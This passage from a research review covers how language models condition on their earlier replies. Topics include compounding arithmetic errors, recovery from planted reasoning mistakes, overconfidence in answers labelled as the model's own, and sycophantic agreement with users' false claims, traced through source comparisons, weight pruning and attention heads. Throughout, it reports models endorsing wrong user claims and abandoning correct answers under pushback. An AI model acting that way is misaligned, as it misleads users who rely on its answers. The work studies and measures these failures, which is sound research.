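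Prompting models to check their own work is a simpler remedy, but it worked poorly. Sinha and colleagues told models to check their previous total on every turn and to add up the whole list again if necessary. Gemma 3, reasoning step by step, became more accurate at first. But the checks filled its context window (the maximum length of its input), and its accuracy collapsed sooner than without them. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved. They reasoned at excessive length and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

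More computation without a chain of reasoning also helped only slightly. The experimenters had Gemma 3 12B answer each turn many times and took a majority vote, using about as many tokens as step-by-step reasoning would have.

### Recovering from an inserted mistake

Thinking only helps if the model can recover from mistakes in its reasoning. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this with maths problems in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. A model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, and a second model inserted an error, such as a misplaced decimal point or a division instead of a multiplication. The first model then continued from the altered text as if it had written all of it.

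In one problem, a worker's overtime rate was 1.2 times her normal pay, and the inserted error changed this to 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B used the wrong figure to calculate an overtime rate of $15, then wrote that the problem gave 1.2, not 1.5, and recalculated. Its results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, show that it did not correct such errors reliably.

| Model | Correct with no inserted error | Correct with an error in its own opening | Correct with an error in another model's opening |
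|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 8.8% |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7% | 9.3% | 9.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 16.3% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 39.0% |
| R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% |

The small models usually failed to recover from a single error near the start, while R1, a thinking model from DeepSeek, almost always recovered. Most models did about equally well whether they or another model had written the opening, but QwQ, the other thinking model, did far worse when another model had written it. Silver and colleagues think that QwQ's self-checking depends on its usual style of writing, which the other model's opening did not prompt. They also warn that errors inserted by another model may be unusually easy to notice, since a model's own errors are ones that already seemed plausible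 to it.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, ran a much larger test on nine open-weight thinking models. They started from problems that every model had solved correctly and interfered with the reasoning at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through. Sometimes they inserted a wrong step or an invented mathematical fact, and sometimes random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. They then sampled eight continuations from each altered text. In most conditions the models still reached the right answer in a majority of the eight nearly every time. Early interference did more damage than late interference, and small models suffered more than large ones.

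Recovery seemed to depend on short expressions of doubt such as "wait" or "let me check", which inserted errors tended to trigger. Paraphrasing the reasoning kept its content and added nothing false, but removed much of the hesitant tone. Fewer expressions of doubt followed, and accuracy fell. So the style of the earlier text matters as well as its content, and confident text may make later checking less likely. Recovery also lengthened the reasoning, which could become more than three times as long after noise or misleading insertions.

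How much a mistake hurts a model depends on the type of mistake and the size of the model. In *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), Aravindan and Kejriwal tested 13 models and found that small ones lost 50–60% of their accuracy after an arithmetic error in the reasoning, while large ones lost much less. Unit-conversion mistakes remained a problem at larger sizes. Small models lost only about 10% after an insertion that the researchers classed as sycophancy. Recovering from mistakes is also a separate skill from avoiding them. In *Evaluating Long-Horizon Reasoning and Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Schweim and Ahmad (2026) report that GPT-5 led on both, but that some smaller models recovered well even though they could not get far through a long chain of tasks.

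These recoveries are consistent with the running-sum result. A thinking model that meets one odd step in its reasoning can compare it with the problem and write a correction, but a model that must reply with only a number after 99 previous replies has no room to write one. Ordinary chat replies fall in between, because they leave room for a correction but the format doesn't prompt the model to look for a mistake.

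### Copying and pattern continuation

A wrong total can make the next addition less accurate. Sinha and colleagues suggest this is because models spend most of their training learning to predict how a text continues, and a text with many mistakes so far will probably contain more. They compare the effect to findings that a model's personality can drift in a long conversation, in this case towards a personality that makes errors.

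A related explanation is in-context learning, the ability of language models to pick up a task from examples in the input. A history with 50 wrong totals gives the model 50 examples of incorrect addition. A model that is good at learning from examples might learn to make similar errors, which could explain why increasing model size did not help.

This explanation would also apply to mistakes the model didn't make itself. Ding, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *A Static Evaluation of Code Completion by Large Language Models*, had models complete 100,000 Python functions from public projects, where people had written the preceding code. When that code already used a name without defining it, a model with 2 billion parameters made the same type of error in 26% of its completions, against about 3% otherwise. For a rarer error, a text template with nothing to fill in, the rates were 21% and about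 0.1%. Across the error types, the rate was roughly 7 to 200 times higher when the preceding code contained the same type. Ding and colleagues suggest in-context learning as the cause, but the study shows only a correlation, and an unusual project could lead both its programmers and the model into the same error. About three quarters of the undefined-name errors also occurred after code that had no undefined names.

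Models can repeat a mistake even when the input plainly marks it as one. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), six small models became more likely to issue a command they had just seen fail. The presence of the command in the input accounted for roughly 70–90% of the increase, and marking it as failed slightly strengthened the effect. In multiple-choice tests of seven open-weight models, *Pigeonholing* (2026) found that more than 75% of wrong choices repeated a wrong answer already in the conversation.

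*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) used programming problems to test whether any extra text distracts small models. Showing them their own failed program lowered their scores by 6.1 percentage points compared with letting them start afresh, but showing them a similar amount of correct code from other problems did not. The paper attributes the harm to self-conditioning. However, the failed program was both incorrect and written for the same problem, unlike the other code, so we can't tell which difference mattered. The disadvantage disappeared at 7 billion parameters, where a model that reflected on its failure did slightly better than one that started afresh.

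In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) followed up the running-sum experiment with an even simpler task. Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, numbered each record in a long series. Without interference, it made no errors in 8,000 steps. When Serval added 10 to a single number in the model's history, the model continued from the false number in all 20 runs without correcting it. When each later message began with a reminder of the true count, the model returned to the right number in all 20 runs, usually at the next step.

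After the change, each number was exactly one more than the last, so by the standard of turn accuracy the model made no new errors and only carried the old one forward. In the running-sum experiment, the wrong history made new errors more likely. That is a different effect and probably needs a different explanation, because a model can carry an error forward just by treating the last number in the record as correct. Serval notes that "pattern continuation", the name he chose in advance for this outcome, implies more about the mechanism than the behaviour can establish.

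Copying alone does not explain how stronger models respond to earlier mistakes. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026), Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 take over tasks, such as filling in a weekly plan, after another model had entered a wrong value. With the record unchanged, the two models got 50% of the next few entries right. The researchers then rewrote the record to show the earlier model entering the right value, but left the wrong one in the plan. Accuracy fell to 44%, though it should have risen if the models were only copying what they saw. A truthful note that identified the mistake and gave the right value raised accuracy to 66%, compared with 51% for an empty note of the same length.

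This complicates the idea that a correct history is always better. In the running-sum task, the total exists only in the conversation, so correcting it removes the mistake. In the weekly plan, the altered record hid a mistake that was still there. Pakhomov and colleagues point out that earlier work had shown self-conditioning only in tasks where nothing outside the record could contradict it. Their own study isn't a clean test of self-conditioning, because the mistakes came from other models and the comparison included no mistake-free task.

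### Why sums do not settle the question of agreement

In the running-sum task, the user sends a word and the experimenter plants a wrong total in the assistant's earlier reply. Nobody claims that the total is right, so the experiment did not need to separate the effect of that reply from the effect of a user's false claim, as a test of agreement must.

Turn accuracy would also count the investment example's answer of $100,000 after six cycles as a success, because it follows correctly from the false premise. A new error there would be agreeing with the user's next, unrelated false claim. The running-sum result makes it more plausible that agreement spreads this way, but a wrong addition is a slip in a skill, whereas a model that agrees with a false claim endorses something it would otherwise reject. The early snowballing result is a closer match, since ChatGPT and GPT-4 also endorsed claims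 that they could reject elsewhere. However, the first mistake in that study was the model's own guess, and no user had pressed for it.

The experiment did not test whether it matters that the mistakes are the model's own, either. It always presented the wrong totals as the assistant's replies, never as coming from the user or another program. The results on human-written code suggest that a model can pick up mistakes no matter who made them.

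The running-sum task repeats one exchange a hundred times, which gives a model an unusually clear pattern to continue. Sinha and colleagues suggest testing more varied actions. A real conversation changes subject and format, so a pattern of errors in it would be much harder to pick up. But agreement has a recognisable form, since replies that begin with "You're right" look alike whatever the subject.

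If models continue that form, correct agreements should have the same effect as mistaken ones. A user who makes ten true statements and then wrongly says that the investment breaks even might get an eleventh "You're right", even though the model has made no earlier mistake. An experiment on agreement therefore needs to test histories of correct agreements as well as mistaken ones, and to account for a user who has been right ten times deserving a little more trust.

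## Whether a model takes its earlier answer as evidence

A model treats its earlier answer as evidence if seeing the answer in the conversation makes it more confident that the answer is true. This makes sense only if the answer was more likely to appear there if it was true than if it was false.

### Counting one opinion twice

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and a model that is 60% confident in A answers "A". On the next turn, it rereads this reply as though it came from an independent witness who is right 70% of the time. Such a witness says "A" 70% of the time when A is true and 30% of the time when it is false, so Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of A by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. If the model repeats its answer and counts each repetition as another witness, its confidence climbs quickly.

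| Restatements counted | Odds in favour of A | Confidence in A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 1 | 3.5 | 78% |
| 2 | 8.2 | 89% |
| 3 | 19.1 | 95% |

It is a mistake to treat the model's replies as independent evidence, because they all come from the same weights and the same question. A model that is 60% confident in A will write "A" about 60% of the time whether or not A is true. Each repetition should therefore multiply the odds of A by 0.6/0.6 = 1, which leaves the confidence at 60%. The model may be right 70% of the time on questions of this kind, but the 60% already reflects the knowledge behind that accuracy.

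An earlier answer is evidence if it was based on information the model can no longer see. Suppose the model looked the question up before its first reply, using a tool that is right 90% of the time, and the system then dropped the result from the record. Because the reply reflects that result, it multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9 and justifies a confidence of 93%. Sound reasoning that was later discarded would count in the same way. The model should count the answer only once, though, because repeating it adds no new evidence.

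A bare "A" doesn't show whether a search came before it. If half of such replies came from a search and half from the 60% lean, "A" would appear 75% of the time when A is true (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) and 35% of the time when it is false (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6). That multiplies the odds by about 2.1 and justifies a confidence of 76%, close to the imaginary witness's 78%. So trusting earlier answers could be about right on average but wrong whenever there was no search, as with an agreement error.

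### Mistaking an action for an observation

A model could learn to treat its earlier answer as evidence just by learning to predict text well. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain why with a game in which one box contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of these games will learn, correctly, that the prize is in whichever box the player opens.

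Now the model takes the expert's place but isn't told where the prize is. The expert opened each box half the time, so the model picks one at random. But once "opens box 1" is in the record, the model applies what it learned and predicts with certainty that box 1 contains the prize. If it had picked box 2, it would have predicted with the same certainty that the prize was there. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

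Their solution comes from the mathematics of causation. Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box that the player opens. When the expert plays, θ determines a, so seeing a reveals θ, and P(θ = a | a) = 1. When the model picks at random, its choice doesn't depend on where the prize is. The notation do(a) marks an action set independently of θ, and P(θ = a | do(a)) is still 1/2. The model can learn from the consequences of its action, such as a frog jumping out, but not from the fact that it acted.

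The delusion can persist despite evidence against it. In a longer example, the best of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. A model that treats its own choices as the expert's will take playing machine 3 as evidence that it is the best, and multiply the odds of that, relative to any other machine, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. If the machine then pays nothing, the model multiplies the odds by 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. The odds therefore double every time the model plays the machine and loses, because 6 × 1/3 = 2.

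In one simulated run of 20 rounds, machine 1 was the best, but the model played machine 3 nineteen times and won only five rounds. Two of the three runs of this kind settled on a wrong machine. In each of three other runs, the model treated its past choices as interventions and played the best machine in at least four of the last five rounds.

Language models learn from text written by people who usually had some reason for what they wrote. Someone who writes "yes, that breaks even" may have done the sum, or may know that the 10% gain is a share of the original stake. If a model draws the same conclusions from a "yes" it generated itself, it infers a reason that never existed. Unlike exposure bias, this problem would remain even if the model imitated people perfectly.

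Ortega and colleagues say the problem disappears if the text doesn't depend on hidden information, and is small if the rest of the conversation makes that information clear. Training can also address it if an expert supplies the right next step in situations the model's own actions led to, as in DAgger. Only experiments can show whether a chatbot uses the assistant label to discount its own words.

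*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) examined a real language model playing a game in which, as in the Hangman conversation, the model was supposed to have made a secret choice but had written nothing down. When the model later stated a choice, that choice came from random sampling. Its later preference still matched the stated choice in about 99% of continuations, and its explanations gave reasons for it.

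### Showing and hiding the first answer

An experimenter can remove a language model's earlier answer from the conversation and test what the model would say without it. This is harder with people, because they remember their answers. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 or 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. A second message passed on advice from another model, along with the adviser's supposed accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%. The first model then gave a final answer.

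The researchers invented the adviser, so they could make it agree, disagree or give no answer. They either showed the model its first answer or replaced it with "xx". They asked Gemma 3 12B, the main model they tested, 2,000 questions under every combination of these conditions.

| Advice | Changed its answer, first answer shown | Changed its answer, first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing | 39.2% | 85.0% |
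| None | 0% | about 12% |
| Supporting | 0% | near 0% |
| Average | 13.1% | 32.5% |

(The 12% is not in the paper, but follows from the other figures.)

Some of the difference is harmless, because random sampling will sometimes change an answer that the model can't see. But showing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it. When the model received no advice and its answer was hidden, its final confidence almost exactly matched Bayes' rule. Showing the answer made that confidence about 0.21 too high on a scale from 0 to 1, although the model had received no new information.

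Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, after a similar effect in people. In one experiment they cite, people judged the general direction of a field of moving dots, then estimated the exact direction, and their estimates leaned heavily towards their first judgement. Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their answers more often when those answers were visible. A small DeepSeek model did not follow advice at all, so the researchers could not analyse it in the same way.

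One possible explanation is that the model copies its old answer without looking at the question again. To test this, the researchers asked which of two numbers was even, which the model always got right, and then replaced its answer in the record with the wrong one. The model abandoned the planted answer 74.5% of the time but its own correct answer only 8.8% of the time, so it was not copying blindly. But the question was very easy, and a model might rely more on its old answer when it can't easily check that answer.

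Another possibility is that models rely more on text in their input than on facts stored in their weights. To test this, the researchers invented cities with four-letter names and put 400 of them, with their latitudes, into the input. The bias remained even though the facts were now in the input too. The model changed its answer 17.2% of the time when it could see that answer and 33.2% of the time when it could not.

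### Whether it matters whose answer it is

In the last of these experiments, Kumaran and colleagues told the model that the first answer came from a different language model of similar size, and the bias disappeared. The model changed its answer 33.2% of the time when the first answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, not a significant difference.

Gemma gave weight to its own earlier answer and apparently ignored the other model's, which is the opposite of what a good reasoner would do. Another model's answer deserves some weight because it might draw on different training data or make different mistakes. A reasoner's own earlier answer deserves no weight unless it was based on information the reasoner can no longer see.

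The closest replication so far is *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026). They placed an answer to a multiple-choice question in either the assistant's turn or the user's message, then asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct. They tested all four options this way, so three quarters of the answers were wrong and the model had not necessarily chosen any of them.

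Six open-weight models were more confident in an answer when it appeared under the assistant label than when it appeared in the user's message. The average difference was 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how the researchers asked, and 8 to 22 points for GPT-5.2. Only one of the four options can be right, so confidence in them should add up to 100%. The total averaged between 135% and 243% when the options came in the user's message, and between 198% and 315% when they came in the assistant's turn.

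The size of this "ownership bias" varied a lot. On school maths problems it was only 1 to 9 points for Qwen3 30B and 2 to 3 points for Gemma 3 27B, perhaps because those models could easily check the answers. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (Zhuang et al., 2025), an earlier study, also found that the bias depended on the prompt and might be weaker in larger models. It was stronger when the models appeared to think they controlled the choice.

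Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues contrast their result with sycophancy, which they would expect to raise a model's confidence in the user's answers. But their user did not defend the answer or even claim to believe it. The user's message presented a question "with answer", and one version then asked about "the answer", while the assistant version asked about "your answer". The experiment therefore compares the model's own answer with one attributed to nobody in particular, and does not test how a model responds to a user who insists on a claim.

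The assistant label also affects whether models point out mistakes. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted an error, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's own reasoning and asked it to check the work. In other versions, they added an exact copy of the error as a user message, the output of a tool or a note in the system's memory. Explicit corrections rose by 23 to 93 percentage points in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task. Llama 3.3 70B never flagged the arithmetic errors in its own reasoning, but flagged 60% of them when the copy came from the user and 87% when it came from memory.

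That comparison changes two things at once, because the model saw the error twice when there was an outside source and once when there was not. In a follow-up with Qwen2.5 72B, setting the copy apart with brackets or tags accounted for some of the increase, and the role label accounted for the rest. There were also only 30 cases per combination.

The models often reached the right final answer even when they did not mention the error, so failing to mention an earlier mistake doesn't prove that a model believes it. In the investment example, an assistant might correctly answer $94,148 after six cycles without mentioning that its earlier "yes" was wrong, leaving the user with two incompatible statements.

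### Too stubborn and too easily swayed

Kumaran and colleagues also found an opposite effect, in which the model overreacted to disagreement. When the adviser disagreed and the first answer was hidden, the model's confidence moved 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule. When the adviser agreed, it moved only 1.10 times as far. The model also overreacted to disagreement when it could see its first answer, by a factor of 2.0 after the researchers subtracted the confidence boost from seeing it.

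For example, suppose a model is 80% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The odds fall from 4 to 4 × 0.3/0.7 = 1.7, so the model's confidence should drop to 63% and it should keep its answer. A drop 2.58 times as large would lower its confidence to about 37%, and the model would switch answers.

The overreaction was clearest when the adviser was right 50% of the time on questions with two options, which is no better than a coin toss. When this adviser disagreed and the first answer was hidden, the model switched more than half the time unless its confidence was above 77%. For advisers with 60% and 70% accuracy, the thresholds were 92% and 96%. A Bayesian would switch only when its confidence was below the adviser's accuracy, so its thresholds would be 50%, 60% and 70%.

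Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may make models too deferential. Models similarly treat a user's claims as evidence, though the disagreement here came from another model. Seeing its own answer can therefore partly protect a model from being too deferential.

This protection does not depend on whether the answer is right. Suppose a model gets 750 of 1,000 two-option questions right, and an adviser then contradicts every answer. If the model switches at the rates in the experiment, 85% with the answer hidden and 39.2% with it shown, it ends up with about 325 right answers in the first case and 554 in the second. If it had started with only 250 right answers, it would end up with 675 when the answer was hidden and 446 when it was shown. (This assumes that right and wrong answers are equally easy to dislodge. In fact the model switched less when it was more confident,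 which should help it keep right answers.)

Newer models also tend to stick with answers already visible in the conversation. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed conversations with eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, most of them with reasoning switched off. The models judged whether the narrator of a short story had done something wrong. In one test with nine of the models, the researchers inserted a verdict the model rarely gave into the assistant's turn, then asked again without any pushback. The models returned to their usual verdict 53% as often as they would have if they had ignored the inserted one, and 37–40% as often when the inserted verdict came with a rationale.

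A rationale did much less to protect a verdict once the user disagreed, reducing the effect of the disagreement by an average of only 3 percentage points compared with the bare verdict. Text of the same length that claimed careful thought but gave no argument provided much of the same protection, which is hard to explain if the models were weighing the reasons for the earlier verdict.

On arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did seem to use the reasoning. When the record contained a correct step-by-step derivation, pushback made the model abandon the right answer 4–6 percentage points more often. When the record contained only the final value and verdict, the increase was 17–32 points. Faulty derivations also reduced the effect of pushback on wrong answers, by 29 points in one condition and 41 in another. Still, when challenged, the model corrected faulty derivations 57% and 38% of the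 time in those conditions, and abandoned correct ones 6% and 4% of the time. These results may not generalise. On a fresh set of problems, it was not clear that correct derivations made the model more likely to keep the right answer, and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the reverse effect in one condition.

### Whether confidence builds up over several turns

If a model double-counts its answer, as in the double-counting example, its confidence should rise each time it restates that answer. Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, tested this by asking a question and then making four neutral requests, such as "Can you elaborate on that in more detail?" He expected confidence to rise, but it did not rise significantly in any of the three models. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence fell by 0.032, while GPT-5.2's and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose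 by 0.007 and 0.001.

This is weak evidence against double counting. Each model answered only 15 questions in the multi-turn condition. On factual questions, confidence began at 98–100%, so it could hardly rise. Open-ended questions left more room for change, and on these Claude's confidence fell by 0.094 and GPT-5.2's rose by 0.026, but each model answered only five of them. The method is also unclear, because the paper describes asking about confidence only once per conversation, which would not be enough to measure a change.

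Harshavardhan nevertheless argues that earlier answers disrupted the models' calibration, meaning how well their confidence matched their accuracy. In a control condition, Gemini answered the same question five times in separate conversations, and its calibration error fell from 0.327 on the first attempt to 0.005 on the second. He interprets this drop as a natural improvement that seeing earlier answers prevents. But because the conversations were separate, the first attempt could not have affected the second. The drop probably comes from the scoring or the small sample.

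A more general test uses the fact that a Bayesian reasoner can't predict which way its own beliefs will move. If it expects to be more confident tomorrow, it should already be more confident today. *Martingale Score*, a 2025 paper, applies this test to language models to look for "belief entrenchment", a systematic tendency to update towards one's existing view whatever the evidence.

Reasoning models do not always become entrenched in their earlier beliefs. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) tracked models' beliefs as they searched for the best candidate in biochemical problems, and concluded that the results rule out entrenchment. The models overreacted to new information and seemed to overwrite most of their prior beliefs at the first step. This fits the view that self-delusion matters less when a model receives informative results from outside,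 which a conversation does not provide if the user only asks for more detail.

*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the same condition to a model that conditions only on its own generated answers. However, a model could satisfy the condition and still be strongly influenced by its earlier answers. For example, suppose an urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball, and each ball drawn at random is put back with another of the same colour. After the first draw, the chance of red is either 2/3 or 1/3, which averages to the original 1/2. Later draws produce no predictable drift either, but each urn settles at a different mixture that depends heavily on the first few draws. A model whose answers behaved this way would satisfy the condition, even though its final view depended largely on what it happened to write first. Comparing the model's responses when its earlier answers are shown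 and when they are hidden would reveal the influence.

### Evidence, consistency and pattern continuation

A model might repeat an earlier answer for at least three reasons. It might take the answer as evidence that the claim is true. It might repeat the answer to stay consistent, whether or not the answer is true. Or it might be continuing a pattern in the text so far. These explanations predict different results when an experimenter changes the conversation history.

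| Change to the record | Evidence | Consistency | Pattern continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute the answer to an equally reliable model | Influence stays or grows | Influence disappears | Influence stays, if the text and format do |
| Say that the answer was a random guess | Influence disappears | Influence stays | Influence stays |
| Ask an unrelated question next | Little influence | Little influence | Style and recurring errors carry over |

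Gemma's behaviour when the answer came from another model best fits the consistency explanation. Kumaran and colleagues favour this explanation, but they also suggest that a visible answer stands in for the evidence that produced it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues similarly propose that a model treats having given an answer as a sign that it was confident in it. On this view, the model does treat its answer as evidence, but overestimates how reliable its own answers are compared with another model's.

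The rise in confidence does not show whether the model takes its earlier answer as evidence. Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence by how likely the model was to choose an option as its final answer. A tendency to stay consistent would raise that likelihood even if the model's estimate of what is true had not changed. Asking directly whether the answer is correct, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did, is a better measure, but the same tendency might also lead the model to say that its earlier answer is correct.

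Pattern continuation does not explain these results well, because each city question had only one earlier answer and changing who it was attributed to was alone enough to remove the effect. It more plausibly explains the results of the running-sum task. More than one explanation may apply to the same conversation.

None of these experiments told the model that its earlier answer was a random guess. In the investment example, an experimenter could keep the user's claim and the assistant's "yes" but add a note that the "yes" was an automatic reply, sent before anyone had done the calculation. If the model was treating the "yes" as evidence, it should be less likely to answer $100,000. If it was only trying to be consistent, the note should make little difference. The control condition would need a note that also mentions the calculation, because the mention alone might prompt the model to do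 it.

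## How a user's claims change answers over several turns

In the investment example, the user's false claim could lead the model to answer $100,000 even if its own "yes" had no effect. In any conversation where an assistant agrees more and more, the user's messages alone could be the cause. We need to know how much those messages change the model's answers on their own before we can tell what its earlier replies add.

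### The same claim from different sources

Shapira and colleagues measured this in two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, and two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. They again compared answers to multiple-choice questions with and without a claim endorsing a wrong option. To make the option tempting, they chose the wrong answer that Llama 3.3 70B rated most likely. They also varied the source of the claim: the user, a friend of the user, a professor, a textbook, several independent experts or a lookup tool.

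The models followed false claims from all of these sources. They followed the user more often than the friend, and credible outside sources far more often than the user. The lookup tool was especially influential, and most models were swayed nearly as much when the user only reported what the tool had returned. In another test, the user and a credible source endorsed different wrong answers in the same prompt, and models that changed their answer mostly chose the source's answer.

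The models also followed a source more often when the prompt stated a higher accuracy for it (20%, 50% or 90%). Each question has ten options, so even a source that is right 20% of the time does better than guessing. If its mistakes are spread evenly over the nine wrong options, its endorsement of an answer should multiply the odds that the answer is correct by 0.2/(0.8/9) = 2.25. A user who just says "I believe the answer is B" doesn't state an accuracy, so the model has to estimate how much the user knows.

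In most of these prompts the claim came in the first message, so there was no earlier reply for the model to condition on. The researchers found the same patterns when the model answered before they made the claim. The rates at which models adopted a particular wrong answer in the two settings were moderately correlated (r = 0.49). Shapira and colleagues conclude that factual sycophancy is a failure of "in-context updating", the general process by which models revise their answers when they receive new information. On this view, the model gives too much weight to the user's word as evidence.

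### Whether models agree to win approval

The more familiar explanation is that models learn to please people. In preference training, people compare replies, and developers train the model to produce the kind people prefer. Shapira and colleagues summarise earlier research in which both people and the automated raters trained to imitate them gave higher ratings to replies that affirmed the user. Training can therefore reward agreement even when the user is wrong.

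If a model agrees to win approval, it should agree less when the user can't see the answer. The researchers told models either that the user would see the answer and might respond, or that only a private grader would see it. In both versions, they said the score depended only on factual correctness. The user's false claim shifted the answers by a similar amount either way. The models used the instructions in a separate decision whose payoff depended on whether the user received the reply, so they had not simply ignored them.

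This is good evidence against the idea that models work out who is watching and adjust their answers. It is much weaker evidence against the idea that preference training causes sycophancy, because training could instil a habit of agreeing whether or not the user is present. Such a habit might explain why the models followed the user more often than the friend. The two accounts are also compatible, since models may have a general tendency to learn from their input, and preference training may have raised the weight they give to one source.

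To find out whether sycophancy and useful updating depend on the same weights, Shapira and colleagues looked for the weights behind sycophancy in two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They started with 512 sycophantic replies from each model. Setting a weight w to zero changes the loss ℓ on a reply by roughly −w × ∂ℓ/∂w, and a higher loss means a less likely reply. The researchers calculated this change for each candidate weight and left unchanged the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions. They then set 1,000 of the other weights to zero, about one in ten million, choosing those whose removal should most suppress the sycophantic replies.

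The pruned models gave in to users less often, even on new questions and with new wording, and did about as well as before at reading, factual recall and coding. But they also became less responsive to experts, textbooks and tools, including when those sources were right. When the researchers repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, roughly a third of the 1,000 weights matched those from the original search. Repeating the original search with fresh examples gave an overlap of 70–85%, so giving in to users and accepting claims from reliable sources seem to depend on some of the same weights, but not all.

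This helps explain why Claude Opus 5 rarely adopted suggestions from anyone, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted most of them. The same trade-off appeared within individual models. System prompts that warned against deferring to the user reduced that deference but also made models less likely to follow reliable sources, and the two effects were closely correlated (0.87 in the four commercial models). A test that counts only how often a model defers will therefore favor a model that never changes its answer.

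### The same components with and without an earlier answer

In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied where a user's opinion enters the computation in three open-weight models with 7–9 billion parameters. They focused on attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. They ran each question once without an opinion and once with a user endorsing a wrong answer. Then they copied one head's output from the first run into the second and measured how far the answer moved back towards the correct one. A large shift back indicates that the head contributed to the opinion's effect.

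In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the user's opinion had an effect from about layer 12, before the answer began to form at about layer 17. A small set of attention heads in the earlier layers carried the opinion. Switching them off removed most of the sycophantic agreement and barely affected accuracy on questions where the user gave no opinion. In the other two models, the opinion was spread over more heads.

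The researchers then tested conversations in which the model first answered correctly and the user rejected the answer and proposed a wrong one. Eight of the ten most influential early heads were the same as in the original test, which had no earlier reply, so these heads can influence the answer without one. At least in small models that give way once, agreement after pushback seems to rely mostly on the same route as agreement with a claim in the first message.

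When the user asked "Are you sure?" without proposing an answer, only four of the ten heads were the same. Several of the others carried information about the correct answer and apparently suppressed it. The model's first answer was always correct in this experiment, so we can't tell whether these heads were responding to the earlier reply or to an answer the model had worked out again. The model's earlier output may therefore matter here, but if so, it would be helping the model abandon its answer, which is the opposite of agreement reinforcing itself.

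### What multi-turn tests count

Many tests of sycophancy challenge a model after it has answered. In the 2024 FlipFlop experiment, Laban and colleagues found that models performed worse after being challenged with questions like "Are you sure?" Later tests added more rounds and different kinds of pressure, but they do not all measure the same thing.

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) re-examined several of these tests alongside a new one. In SycEval, a test from 2025, a model answers mathematical and medical questions and then receives rebuttals at four levels: a plain contradiction, a claim of expertise, an argument and a made-up citation. Each level includes everything in the levels below it. Any change in correctness counts as sycophancy, including a change from wrong to right. According to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026),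 the overall rate was 58.2%, with changes from right to wrong in 14.7% of cases. About three quarters of the changes counted as sycophancy therefore made the answer correct.

SycEval also reports how often sycophancy persists from one rebuttal to the next. Persistence alone doesn't show that a model gets stuck in agreement, because a model that corrects a mistake and keeps the correct answer counts as persistent too. And since the stronger rebuttals repeat the weaker ones, an answer may stay changed only because the user is still applying the same pressure.

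The result also depends on which model grades the replies. Pulipaka and colleagues repeated SycEval on 400 questions with GPT-5.6 Luna. GPT-4o flagged 93 replies to the strongest rebuttal as sycophantic, while Gemini 3.8 Flash, grading the same replies, flagged 40. The Pulipaka team's own judge cleared 20 of those 40. The researchers read those 20 and found that nine were proper corrections and eleven had kept a correct answer that the grader misread.

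SYCON Bench, also from 2025, runs for five rounds. In its debate setting, the user repeats the same generic disagreement word for word, and the benchmark records when the model first abandons its position and how often it changes sides. Real users don't always just repeat themselves. To test the benchmark when the user has a point, Pulipaka and colleagues applied it to 55 conversations in which the user brings good new evidence partway through, a case it was not designed for. It recorded a flip in 25 of them, but their own judge found nothing wrong in 14 of those 25. The judge also found nine conversations in which the model accommodated the user without changing sides, so the benchmark recorded no flip.

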